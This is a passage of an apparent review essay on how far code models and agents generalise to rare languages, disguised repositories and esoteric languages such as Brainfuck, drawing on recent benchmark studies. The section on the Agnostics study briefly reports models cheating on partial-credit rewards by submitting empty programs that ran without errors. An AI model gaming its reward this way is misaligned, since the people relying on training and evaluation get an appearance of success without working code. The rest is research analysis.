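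Cai and colleagues overcame the all-failures problem in mathematics by first training models to imitate a few worked solutions. They gave each model 256 attempts per problem, picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what it could solve, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions before starting reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This is compatible with Yue's position, since the new ideas could have come from the teacher. But it also suggests that a developer may need only a few examples to make a rare pattern learnable.

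### How far a trained skill carries over

Sun and colleagues tested what else a model can do after such training, using programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. They trained Qwen3-4B on 6,000 basic tasks of six kinds, including ones with a rotating container, a moving container or added gravity. The trained model solved 70% to 85% of new basic tasks, 50% to 75% of slightly harder ones and less than 10% of hard ones.

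After training, the model was surprisingly good at combining skills. It solved 60% to 70% of tasks that joined two features it had practised separately, such as a moving container with gravity, compared with almost none before. Sun and colleagues think code makes this easier because a program can often join two modules without a new idea. The model still solved almost no tasks with a different kind of motion, such as a ball whose path repeated perfectly. A fully correct simulator should handle that case too, so the model had probably learned to write programs that suited the usual cases.

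Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found similar results across a wider range of subjects. They compared 18 models trained by reinforcement learning with the same models before that training. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points on the kinds of task used in training and fell by 3.2 points on other kinds. When they trained copies of one small model on a single subject each, gains carried over between mathematics and code but not from either to fields such as law and medicine.

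### Practice in rare programming languages

Manufactoria is artificial, but reinforcement learning also works on real languages that are rare in public code. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) used it to train models to write Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran. The Stack v2 has about 200 gigabytes of Python but only about 2 gigabytes each of Julia and Fortran. *Agnostics* checks only what a program prints for a given input, so it doesn't need a new test suite for each language, and adding OCaml or Fortran took about an hour.

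They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B for each language on 5,369 competition problems. On 499 other competition problems, pass@1 changed as follows:

| Language | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lua | 11% | 23% |
| Julia | 10% | 22% |
| R | 10% | 15% |
| OCaml | 1% | 7% |
| Fortran | 0% | 15% |

For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model overall, scored 6% in Fortran.

The researchers never showed the model a correct Fortran solution. They included another model's short advice on common Fortran mistakes in the training prompt, but removed it for the test. Before training, the model solved the training problems in only 0.09% of attempts. At that rate, about 3% of groups of 32 attempts would contain a success, which was enough for learning to start. The model had therefore already learned much of what it needed to know about Fortran in pretraining, but it hardly ever combined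 that knowledge into a working program.

In Yue's terms this is sharpening, since the original model could already produce an occasional correct answer. But for a Fortran programmer, the difference between 0% and 15% matters more than the label. The errors also changed as one would expect if the model had become more fluent. In a sample of OCaml programs, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions from 60% to 32%. The share with logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, perhaps because these are easier to see in a program that is otherwise sound.

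Two findings from Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the other studies. First, rewarding partly correct programs led models to cheat, for example by submitting empty programs that ran without errors. Sun and colleagues found that starting with partial credit led to success on one family of Manufactoria puzzles, although they rewarded the fraction of tests passed. Second, imitation did worse than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on almost 2,000 of Sonnet 4's Fortran solutions raised the score to only 3%, but Sonnet 4 was itself weak in Fortran. Reinforcement learning also has a lower limit on model size, since training on the competition problems did not improve two smaller models.

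### From small models to leading systems

These experiments establish that coverage causes part of the performance gap between familiar and rare patterns, and that training can teach a model procedures it previously could not carry out in any realistic number of attempts. They do not show how much of the gap coverage explains in the leading models of 2026. Most of the models tested had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the benefit of rebalancing had already shrunk a great deal between 1 and 4 billion. Larger models may need fewer examples of each pattern, or may have been trained on more.

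Yue's comparison is also hard to repeat on leading systems, because outsiders would need the version of the model from before reinforcement learning, which developers of closed models rarely release. Those developers can run far more reinforcement learning than any of these teams, and they train their models as agents that act over many steps. Yue and colleagues said both changes might overturn their conclusion.

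Training examples for synthetic tasks are also unusually easy to make and check. Sun and colleagues could generate 742 training puzzles of one kind and check every answer automatically. A company's unwritten rule about when to retry a failed payment may come up in only three places in its code, with no test that would catch a violation. PriCoder could turn a documented `timeout` argument into thousands of examples, but it can't generate examples of a rule that nobody has written down.

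## Experiments that disguise familiar code

Outside researchers cannot retrain the leading models, but they can change the code used to test them. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in Django, and a researcher then renames Django's classes and files without changing what the program does. If the agent relied on knowing Django, or on having seen this bug, it may now fail. The drop in its success rate is an estimate of how much it relied on familiar names.

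The estimate is reliable only if the original and disguised versions are equally hard. Most arguments about these experiments are over whether the disguise removed only familiarity or also made the task harder.

### Early tests that altered the rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues invented ThonPy, a version of Python in which list positions start at 1, as in MATLAB and R, instead of 0. GPT-4's pass@1 on the 164 Codex problems fell from 87.4% in Python to 68.2% in ThonPy. Many of those problems have the same solution in both languages. On the 53 where the standard Python solution fails in ThonPy, its score fell from 82.5% to 40.5%.

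To check that GPT-4 had understood the rule, Wu and colleagues also gave it tiny programs that did little more than look up an item in a list. When it answered immediately, it got 78% of these right in ThonPy and 95% in Python. They treat this as evidence that GPT-4 mostly understood the new convention, but errors add up when a program needs several lookups. A model that gets one lookup right 78% of the time will get three in a row right slightly less than half the time, which is enough to explain a fall from 82.5% to 40.5%. GPT-4 may have been able to plan the programs but misapplied the rule while writing them.

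Their arithmetic test is better evidence that familiarity matters. When answering immediately, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 100% of the time in base 10, 82% in base 8 and 63% in base 16, but only 38% in base 11 and 23% in base 9. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16 but rarely use 9 or 11, which is the most plausible reason base 9 was so much harder than base 8.

Altered tasks can also require a skill that the original did not. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) argues that models failed letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet because those puzzles required counting, which the models are bad at, and that the failures are weak evidence about their ability to reason by analogy.

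*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) tested models on programs that swap the names of two built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, for example, a program has to call `print` to get the length of a list. The researchers added a swap like this to each of 1,000 real functions from GitHub, then compared the probabilities that various models assigned to the correct code and to the original code, which the swap had made wrong. Every model gave the wrong code the higher probability every time. In two model families, the larger models favored it more strongly. Chat models that had to choose between the two versions were right at most 18% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%.

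This is a clear case of a common pattern displacing a similar rare one. But few programmers would write such a line, and the models are more than three years old.

### How SchrodingerRepo disguises a repository

Both of those tests changed what the code meant. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to test agents on whole repositories without changing the code's meaning. They first checked how much of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified the models had memorized, because OpenAI had already found signs of contamination in that benchmark.

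In this recall probe, the model saw a task's identifier and a few fragments of the bug report, but no code. Human experts revealed more fragments round by round, from broad to specific, and judged whether the model's answers contained details that the prompt had not supplied. For every model, they found such details in more than 65% of the tasks, and in more than 18% the model recalled part of the actual fix or its tests. The 18% is much stronger evidence of recall, because the 65% includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which someone who knew Django well could sometimes do from the bug report alone.

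Their system, SchrodingerRepo, then disguises each task in four ways:

1. A language model rewords the bug report, and a second one checks that nothing essential is missing.
2. The system renames the repository's own files, modules, classes and functions, one word at a time. If `Query` becomes `Ledger` and `Set` becomes `Suite`, then `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and other names that contain `Query` change to match. Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stay the same.
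3. It shuffles the functions and classes within a file, wherever their order makes no difference to the program.
4. A language model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, including the bug.

The repository on disk keeps its original names. The system translates everything the agent reads into the new names and the agent's commands back into the old ones. A random seed determines the disguise, so one task can have many versions, and later models are less likely to have trained on the version they are tested on.

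Chen and colleagues ran the official tests on every reordered or rewritten repository and kept only those where the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed, which meant the bug was still there and nothing else had visibly broken. Reviewers also compared 100 tasks for each kind of change with the originals and judged that both versions gave an agent equivalent information. These checks are good evidence that the task stayed the same, but they don't establish that the new names are as easy to understand as the old ones.

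### What the disguise cost

The researchers ran four models in mini-SWE-agent, the simple command-line harness, with all four changes at once:

| Model | Pass@1, original | Pass@1, disguised | Actions per task, original | Actions per task, disguised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 | 100 |
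| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51 | 92 |

Gemini's drop is the largest, but Gemini was tested only on the 300 tasks that showed the strongest signs of leakage in the recall probe.

The models kept between 75% and 92% of their original success rates. Even if the whole drop came from lost familiarity, most of their successes did not depend on the names and layout that the disguise removed. But the models may still have recognised Django from what its code does, in which case memory contributed more than the drop suggests.

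Renaming alone lowered scores the most, by 7.4 percentage points for GPT 5.1, 6.4 for GPT-5.4-mini and 6.0 for DeepSeek. Rewording the bug report lowered DeepSeek's score by 2.0 points and did not lower the other two models' scores. Reordering and rewriting each lowered scores by between 0.8 and 3.4 points, but this comparison is slightly biased against them. To save computing time, Chen and colleagues reordered only the files that the gold patch changes and rewrote only the code related to it, whereas the renaming covered the whole repository.

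For both models whose behaviour the researchers analysed in detail, more than 80% of the extra actions were exploration, such as listing directories, searching, reading files and running small experiments. The rest were editing and testing. The agents' main difficulty was apparently finding where to make the repair.

In the task django-11999, a programmer had written their own version of `get_FOO_display()`, and Django was overwriting it with an automatically generated one. With the original names, the agent searched for the method in `django/db/models/`, opened the file that defines fields, and saw that Django installs its own method without checking whether one exists. The fix was to add that check. The run took 37 actions.

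In the disguised version, the file was at `storage_engine/object_models/entries/__init__.py`, and the method's name followed the pattern `render_%s_label`. The agent found the file after listing directories and Python files and searching the source code and tests. It then read the surrounding code, tests and configuration files, and built a small reproduction of the bug to check its understanding. It submitted the same fix after 217 actions.

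Exploring this much can make up for a good deal of unfamiliarity. DeepSeek more than doubled its number of actions and lost only 6 points, while GPT-5.4-mini took far fewer actions and lost 11. DeepSeek also lost less when the researchers asked 144 questions about three other repositories. Its average score fell from 73.0 to 72.4, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 70.4 to 65.7. But on the bug-fixing tasks, the extra exploration increased the amount of text DeepSeek had to process from about 1.0 million to 3.7 million tokens per task.

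### Was the disguised code simply harder?

`LedgerSuite` is a worse name than `QuerySet` for a set of database queries. Even someone who had never heard of Django would probably find the original easier to follow, so part of the drop could come from poorer names.

To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that appeared after GPT-5.4-mini was released. The model could not have seen these tasks in training, so a drop in its success rate would mean the disguise itself made them harder. It solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise.

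Without this control, bad names could explain the whole drop on SWE-bench Verified. But the control is weak. GPT-5.4-mini lost about 24% of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and a 24% loss in successes on the new tasks would have been four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The few new tasks it could solve may also have been so simple that names hardly mattered. The researchers did not run the control on the other three models.

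The number of actions is more informative, since every task contributes to it and not only the 19 successes. It rose by 8% on the new tasks and by 76% on SWE-bench Verified. If poor names were the main problem, the agent should have needed much more exploration in both. Chen and colleagues also report that, among the new tasks, the increase was greater in old and widely used repositories, which the model probably knew. Lost familiarity therefore probably explains most of the extra actions. It plausibly explains most of the lost successes too, but the evidence for that is weaker.

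Familiarity could mean recall of a particular fix or the general knowledge of an experienced Django contributor. Disguising the code removes some of both, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The distinction hardly matters for a company with private code, because a model has neither kind of knowledge about that code.

Other changes clearly do add work. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also altered the SWE-bench Verified repositories without changing their behaviour, but it did so by routing imports through a chain of four intermediate files, placing near-copies beside the file that needed fixing, and moving constants into separate files. The average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files that agents opened rose from about 5 to 13. Any engineer would find such a repository harder to work in, so the 17-point drop is better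 evidence of difficulty tracing tangled code than of dependence on familiar code.

RepoMirage also gives a reason to be cautious about the SchrodingerRepo scores. GPT-5 solved 65.0% of the original tasks in the same harness, far more than the 44.6% that Chen and colleagues report for the newer GPT 5.1. They left the models on default settings, which may have allowed little reasoning. The drop in scores caused by a disguise could also be quite different for today's best models, which solve nearly all of these tasks.

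### Changing the test and keeping the code

In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the code as it was but changed the answer. They collected unit tests from 14 Python repositories, hid the expected value in each, and asked models to predict it. For example, a test might check the shape of a grid that the program builds, and the model would have to follow the calculation through several files to get `(90, 180, 1)`.

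A model could have memorised the published values, so an automated tool wrote a new input for each test, ran the code, and recorded the new output. When the prompt contained exactly the files needed, DeepSeek-R1 correctly predicted 69.1% of the published values and 65.0% of the new ones. GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 58.8%. All seven models did worse on the new values, by 5.4 percentage points on average.

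Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on memorisation. However, the tool had instructions to design a more complex test and consider edge cases, so the new tests may simply be harder. One new input contained invalid attributes that the program should reject, and the models often missed this.

Another RepoReasoner result also suggests that the gap comes from harder tests rather than recall. The average gap shrank to 1.2 points when a basic search tool chose the files, often missing some that were necessary. A memorised answer should help at least as much when the model has less code to work from, so a gap caused by recall should persist. If the new tests are harder to trace, the gap should shrink, because a model without the right files can't trace either version. RepoReasoner is therefore fairly weak evidence of recall.

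### How suddenly performance collapses

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) looked at how suddenly performance declined as well as how far. They reasoned that a memorised solution works only while the input closely matches what the model saw in training, so performance should collapse suddenly as the input changes, but decline gradually if the model has learned the underlying pattern.

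They changed each input in five steps of increasing strength. For tasks that start from code, they gave more and more of the variables random names. For tasks that start from a written description, they paraphrased it more and more heavily. Their measure is the largest drop between one step and the next:

sensitivity = max (P_k − P_(k+1))

where P_k is the model's average score after k steps. Suppose that one model's scores are 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.41, and another's are 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.41. Both lose 0.49 overall, but the first has a sensitivity of 0.41 and the second only 0.10.

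The researchers tested eight open models, with 7 to 33 billion parameters, on 19 benchmarks. They paid particular attention to two that many people suspect leaked into training data. Defects4J is a collection of 854 bugs from real Java projects, and CVEFixes contains repairs of publicly reported security flaws. The models showed little sign of having memorised either. Sensitivity was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other bug-repair benchmarks, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes for every model.

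These results don't show that the benchmarks are clean. Djiré and colleagues point out that a model that has seen the same example very many times may tolerate more noise around it, so its performance may collapse only after larger changes than the ones they tried. A low score could also mean that the model was doing badly from the start and had little performance to lose. A high score can come from a gap in the model's knowledge, without any memorisation.

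StarCoder allows a partial check on the method because, according to Djiré and colleagues, its training data included two of the benchmarks, APPS and CodeContest. Its sensitivity on APPS was about 0.8, far higher than any other model's. That score also stood out from StarCoder's scores on the other benchmarks, including CodeContest. The measure seems to have detected one known case of exposure and missed the other, so a low score is only weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a benchmark.

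### Whether misleading names would slow people too

A sceptic could call all this unfair to the models because people also rely on names, and research on programmers partly supports that objection. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, cite studies in which descriptive names helped programmers find bugs faster and misleading cues gave them a false first impression of what a program did. They don't think anyone should ignore names, but they think it matters whether a reader changes their mind when the code contradicts the name.

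One experiment replaced the names in short pieces of code either with placeholders such as `var0` or with names from an unrelated program. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, generally did worse with placeholders and worse still with misleading names. Their descriptions of the code also shifted towards what the misleading names suggested. Neither different prompts nor extra training removed the effect. It was smaller when the model only had to infer a variable's type and the nearby code determined that type.

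Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compare models directly with people. They gave small open models the same 20 short functions that 50 computer science students had worked on in an earlier study. The task was to predict what each function would output. These are the shares of correct answers for the two best models and for the students, grouped by how much programming experience they reported:

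| | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Beginners | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Intermediates | 45.1% | 43.1% | 37.5% |
| Experts | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

Uninformative names barely affected the two models, so they could apparently follow the logic without them. Misleading names lowered the models' scores by 10 to 12 points, compared with about 8 for beginners and intermediates. The experts did better with misleading names, which Le and colleagues take as a sign that they relied on the structure of the code. That may be right, but the "experts" were undergraduates, and there were too few of them for the rise to be strong evidence.

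The objection is partly correct because misleading names impair many people's performance too, and a drop in a model's score is not enough to show that it lacks understanding. But these models seem to have been affected more than the students were, at least on short functions. The `timeout` argument in `corpnet` also has a misleading name.

Wu and colleagues suggest that people might do worse on altered tasks when time is short but could get them right with enough time to think and revise, though they did not test this on people. By that standard, the agent that worked on django-11999 did well, since it found the same fix, although it needed almost six times as many actions. The tasks that agents failed only in disguised form are harder to judge because Chen and colleagues did not ask engineers to repair the same renamed repositories.

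## Tests in esoteric programming languages

An agent that repairs a disguised copy of Django is still working in Python, which it handles extremely well. A harder test also replaces Python with an unfamiliar language. Esoteric programming languages suit this because their inventors made them as jokes or puzzles, and hardly anyone writes useful software in them. Public code contains few examples, and developers have little reason to train models on more.

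Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, tested models on 80 small problems in five of these languages:

- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which act on a long row of cells that each hold a number from 0 to 255.
- Befunge-98 programs are grids of characters, and execution can move through the grid in four directions.
- Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables, so programmers build everything by applying functions to other functions.
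- Shakespeare programs read like plays. Calling a character "a big big cat" gives that character the value 4, because a cat is worth 1 and each "big" doubles it.

The problems range from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing run of numbers in a list. Each has six tests, and a program has to pass all of them. In Python and JavaScript, the best models solved all 80 problems, so the algorithms were not the obstacle.

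In the esoteric languages, the models got documentation but could not run anything. In some conditions they also got three solved examples, or up to five rounds of revision after seeing how their program had done on the tests. The table gives the best score of any model in any of these conditions, along with the number of GitHub repositories tagged with each language's name:

| Language | Repositories | Best score |
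|---|---:|---:|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

Python has about 340 times as many repositories as Brainfuck and more than 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. In the esoteric languages, the models solved problems only from the easiest quarter of the set.

Solved examples hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but the scores in their results table give a gain of about 0.25. Some of the examples have the same names as test problems, such as adding two integers, so part of the gain may come from copying. Examples can help much more when a rare language resembles a common one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) reports that they raised accuracy in Pyth, a terse relative of Python, from 16.7%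 to 30.8%.

### From logic errors to syntax errors

Most of the failed Brainfuck programs were valid but printed the wrong output. When three of the models wrote programs from the documentation alone, 12% to 20% of their Brainfuck programs had syntax errors and 55% to 65% had logic errors. In Unlambda, 88% to 95% had syntax errors, and in Whitespace all of them did.

Sharma and Chopra think this reflects how much code in each language the models were trained on. A model trained on a little learns what valid code looks like but can't yet express an algorithm in the language, while a model trained on almost none can't write valid code.

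The five languages fit this explanation only loosely. Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98, yet Sharma and Chopra group it with the scarcer languages. Shakespeare has the fewest repositories, but 59.2% of its errors occurred at runtime, according to the *EsoLang-Bench* project page, so the programs that produced them must have been valid.

Models may have failed in Whitespace for a more specific reason. They kept adding visible text to their programs, such as an introduction in English, even when instructed not to, and the researchers' interpreter rejected these programs. The interpreter seems to have been too strict, since Whitespace is supposed to ignore visible characters, but the spaces between the English words would probably have broken the programs anyway.

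It is also unclear which models produced the scores. The current version of the paper lists GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, but an earlier version reports the same scores in every language and condition for their predecessors, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. Three new models would be very unlikely to match the old ones exactly.

### The same problems with tools

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same 80 problems to coding agents. Their scores were far higher, but the test differed from the first one in many ways:

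| | First test | Test of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Five models without a harness | Six models in Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode |
| Languages | Five | Four, without Unlambda, whose interpreter was slow |
| Tools | None | File editing and a command line, so agents could also run Python |
| Trial runs | None, or up to five rounds of feedback | Unlimited |
| Scored attempts | One final program | Up to three submissions |
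| Feedback from the scoring tests | None, or full details of every failure | Whether tests passed, without inputs or expected outputs |
| Memory | Each problem separately | One session for all 80 problems, with files kept |
| Instructions | Language documentation, sometimes with examples | A language reference, plus orders to test thoroughly and use every submission |
| Output limit | 32,000 tokens per answer | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns |
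| Randomness | Low | Each harness's default |
| Limit on running a program | 10 seconds, and 200,000 steps in Befunge-98 | 10 million steps |

(Codex here is OpenAI's current coding agent, not the 2021 model of the same name.) Most of these changes made the test easier, though the agents got less information from the scoring tests than models in the revision conditions did.

The two tests may have used different rules for Shakespeare. A sample program in the first paper contains the line "You are 72", which the agents' language reference lists as invalid.

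These are the shares of problems the agents solved, next to their published scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% | 79.2% |
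| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 76.8% |

The label "xhigh" refers to the model's reasoning setting. Across three sessions, no agent's result in any language varied by more than two problems. The six agents' scores were within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but spanned 88 points in the esoteric languages. A high score on ordinary bug fixing is evidently a poor predictor of how well an agent will cope with an unfamiliar language.

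GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 appear in both tests. GPT-5.4 rose from 6.2% to 98.8% in Brainfuck and from 0% to 100% in Whitespace. Kimi improved much in Whitespace but hardly at all in the other three languages, so access to tools alone was not enough. (The paper's appendix gives the identifier of an older model, Kimi K2 Thinking, for this agent.) The harness probably doesn't explain Kimi's low scores, because Opus and GPT-5.4 each solved only one or two fewer problems per language when Sharma and colleagues moved them to OpenCode, the harness Kimi used.

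An earlier version of *EsoLang-Bench* also tested agents. Codex solved 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems, and Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, solved 12.5%. Both agents had an interpreter, so either the newer models were much better or other details of the later test made a large difference, such as unlimited runs and one long session in which agents could reuse their work.

### Programs that write programs

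The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code they needed, instead of writing that code directly. The prompt did not suggest this approach, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming.

Adding two integers takes more work in Brainfuck than in most languages. Brainfuck reads input one character at a time, so it reads 200 as the codes for "2", "0" and "0", and no cell can hold a number as large as 300. A program that adds 100 and 200 therefore has to store each digit in its own cell and carry, as in addition on paper. Cells have no names, so the programmer also has to remember what each one contains and where the pointer is.

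Opus 4.6 first submitted a hand-written program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-byte output passed all six tests.

A generator tracks the pointer and counts the symbols so that the agent doesn't have to. If the pointer is at cell 2 and the program needs to add 3 to cell 7, the Brainfuck is `>>>>>+++`, or five moves to the right and three additions. An agent can write a Python function that calculates the distance and prints the symbols, and then call `add(7, 3)`. It can combine such functions into larger ones that copy a number, compare two numbers or print a result. Opus kept these functions in a file and reused them for later problems.

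The appendix contains a slightly different account, from a session with looser rules. In that session, the failed first program also came from a generator, which kept each number in a single cell. Opus noticed that large and negative numbers didn't fit, and its second generator again produced 24,500 bytes. The paper may have mixed up the two sessions. If the transcript is right, Opus had to find a representation of numbers that worked in Brainfuck as well as think of using a generator.

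Generators also help explain why Whitespace changed from the hardest language to the easiest. Its commands are ordinary, such as adding two numbers or jumping to a label, and only their spelling is unusual. According to the paper, Opus wrote an 84-line translator for these commands before attempting the first problem. But the project's online summary says the agents solved the Whitespace problems without a generator, so it is unclear how much they needed one.

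### What happened without generators

Sharma and colleagues then banned generators. In Brainfuck, Opus solved 27 of 80 problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98.

The paper describes the rest of the test as unchanged, but according to the appendix, the ban also removed the agents' command line. They could no longer use a script to run many tests or check a calculation, which may have caused part of the drop.

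Even under the ban, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems by writing Brainfuck directly, compared with at most 5 in the first test. Only 20 of the problems are in the easiest group, so at least 9 of the 29 were harder than any problem a model had solved in the first test. The later results make it very hard to believe Sharma and Chopra's suggestion that the complete failure on harder problems reflected fundamental limits in the models.

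The strategy also worked without Python. Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems with JavaScript generators and 55 with Rust generators, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79, respectively. Sharma and colleagues conclude that agents need a familiar language for the generator. But Python, JavaScript and Rust are all familiar and all have named variables and functions, so the comparison doesn't show whether familiarity or those features helped. Testing generators in a rarer practical language, such as Fortran, could help to separate the two.

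### Advice and ready-made code

Weaker agents might have failed because they didn't think of writing a generator, or because they couldn't write one that worked. To find out, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice based on Opus's work. It told them to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as separate digits, build reusable functions and test unusual inputs. In another condition, the agents got the advice together with a small library of helper code, but no solutions to the problems. These are the numbers of problems they solved, out of 80:

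| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini apparently understood the idea but could not build the tools. Haiku could not use the tools even after someone else had built them.

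The Brainfuck library could already do arithmetic on long numbers and print the results, which is most of what several of the easier problems require. Sonnet matched Opus's score with this library, but Opus had written its own tools.

The result for Befunge-98 is harder to explain. The library for that language contained only a simulator that runs Befunge programs, and the agents already had an interpreter. The simulator may have made it easier to run many tests from a script, or the rules may have been clearer in its source code than in the documentation.

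Extra resources mostly helped agents that were already making progress. When the researchers raised the limit on trial runs per problem from 3 to 5, 15 and 30, and then removed it, Opus improved in both languages and Haiku stayed near zero. Opus also solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many output tokens as Sonnet, because each new problem needed less work once Opus had its tools.

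### Reuse or adaptation?

There is some truth to the objection that GPT-5.4 never learned to program in Brainfuck and only found a way to keep programming in Python. Code generators are common in public code, addition with carrying is widely known, and the language reference in the prompt included the Brainfuck commands for copying a cell. GPT-5.4 and Opus also designed their generators in much the same way, with an object that tracks the pointer and allocates named cells. They may have learned this design from similar public code, although two good engineers might also arrive at it independently.

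This explanation is incomplete, because an agent that is good at Python can still fail after being told to write a generator. Sonnet scores less than half a point below Opus on SWE-bench Verified, but the advice did not help it solve any more Brainfuck problems. Every function in the generator has to print correct Brainfuck, and the agent has to work out from failed runs which ones don't.

The written advice supplied the strategy but barely helped, which suggests that devising the strategy was not the main achievement. The best agents stood out because they could turn the strategy into tools that worked under unfamiliar rules.

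Most of this looks like recombination of familiar techniques from Python, compilers and school arithmetic, though some of the agents' decisions may go further. In one problem, the program must check whether a string is a rotation of another, as "cdab" is of "abcd". The usual method is to write one string twice and search for the other inside the result. Opus considered this, judged that searching would be hard to build in Brainfuck, and decided to try each rotation instead. Both methods are well known, but Opus had to work out from the task itself which one suited the tools it had just built.

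The ability is useful however it is described. A programmer who needed a long Brainfuck program would probably write a generator too, and nobody would call that a failure to adapt. The first test, which did not allow this approach, measured whether models could write a program in an awkward language without running it or using any other tool. Few people need to do that, and Sharma and Chopra did not measure how well people would do under those conditions.

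### Are these languages rare or simply hard?

Brainfuck is rare, but its inventor also made it extremely inconvenient to use. Opus generated a 24,500-byte program to add two integers, which takes one short line in Python. If a model wrote those bytes directly and had a 99.99% chance of getting each one right, the whole program would be correct only about 9% of the time. A skilled programmer could write a shorter program but would still have a lot to keep track of.

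Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone can't explain the first test's low scores, because AI systems have won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved open problems in mathematics. The comparison is weak because a model that can find the clever idea a proof may need could still fail to write, without a mistake, the thousands of symbols a Brainfuck program needs.

Differences between the languages also give little support to the idea that rarity alone explains the failures. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the four languages used, yet it was the hardest or joint hardest for five of the six agents. All six did best in Whitespace, which has about a sixteenth as many repositories. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in Shakespeare, the rarest language. At least among very rare languages, the length and awkwardness of the programs seem to matter more than the number of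 public examples.

Rarity probably still explains some of the gap between these languages and Python. The best evidence is an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which a small model learned through training to solve factory puzzles in an invented language, even though the language itself stayed just as hard. No one seems to have run a similar experiment with Brainfuck.

Results from newer models could show whether the weaker agents' difficulties are temporary, but none seem to have been published. This includes results from the retest Sharma and Chopra planned for November 1, 2026, which was to use at least 40 new private problems. We would learn little about the strongest models from the original problems, since GPT-5.4 has already solved 319 of the 320 it attempted as an agent. Those problems and their tests are also public, so newer models may have been trained on them.

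Sharma and colleagues suggest inventing a new language for future tests, so that models could not have seen it in training. To separate the effects of rarity and difficulty, researchers would also have to train copies of a model on different amounts of code in that language.

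## Benchmarks on public, recent and private code

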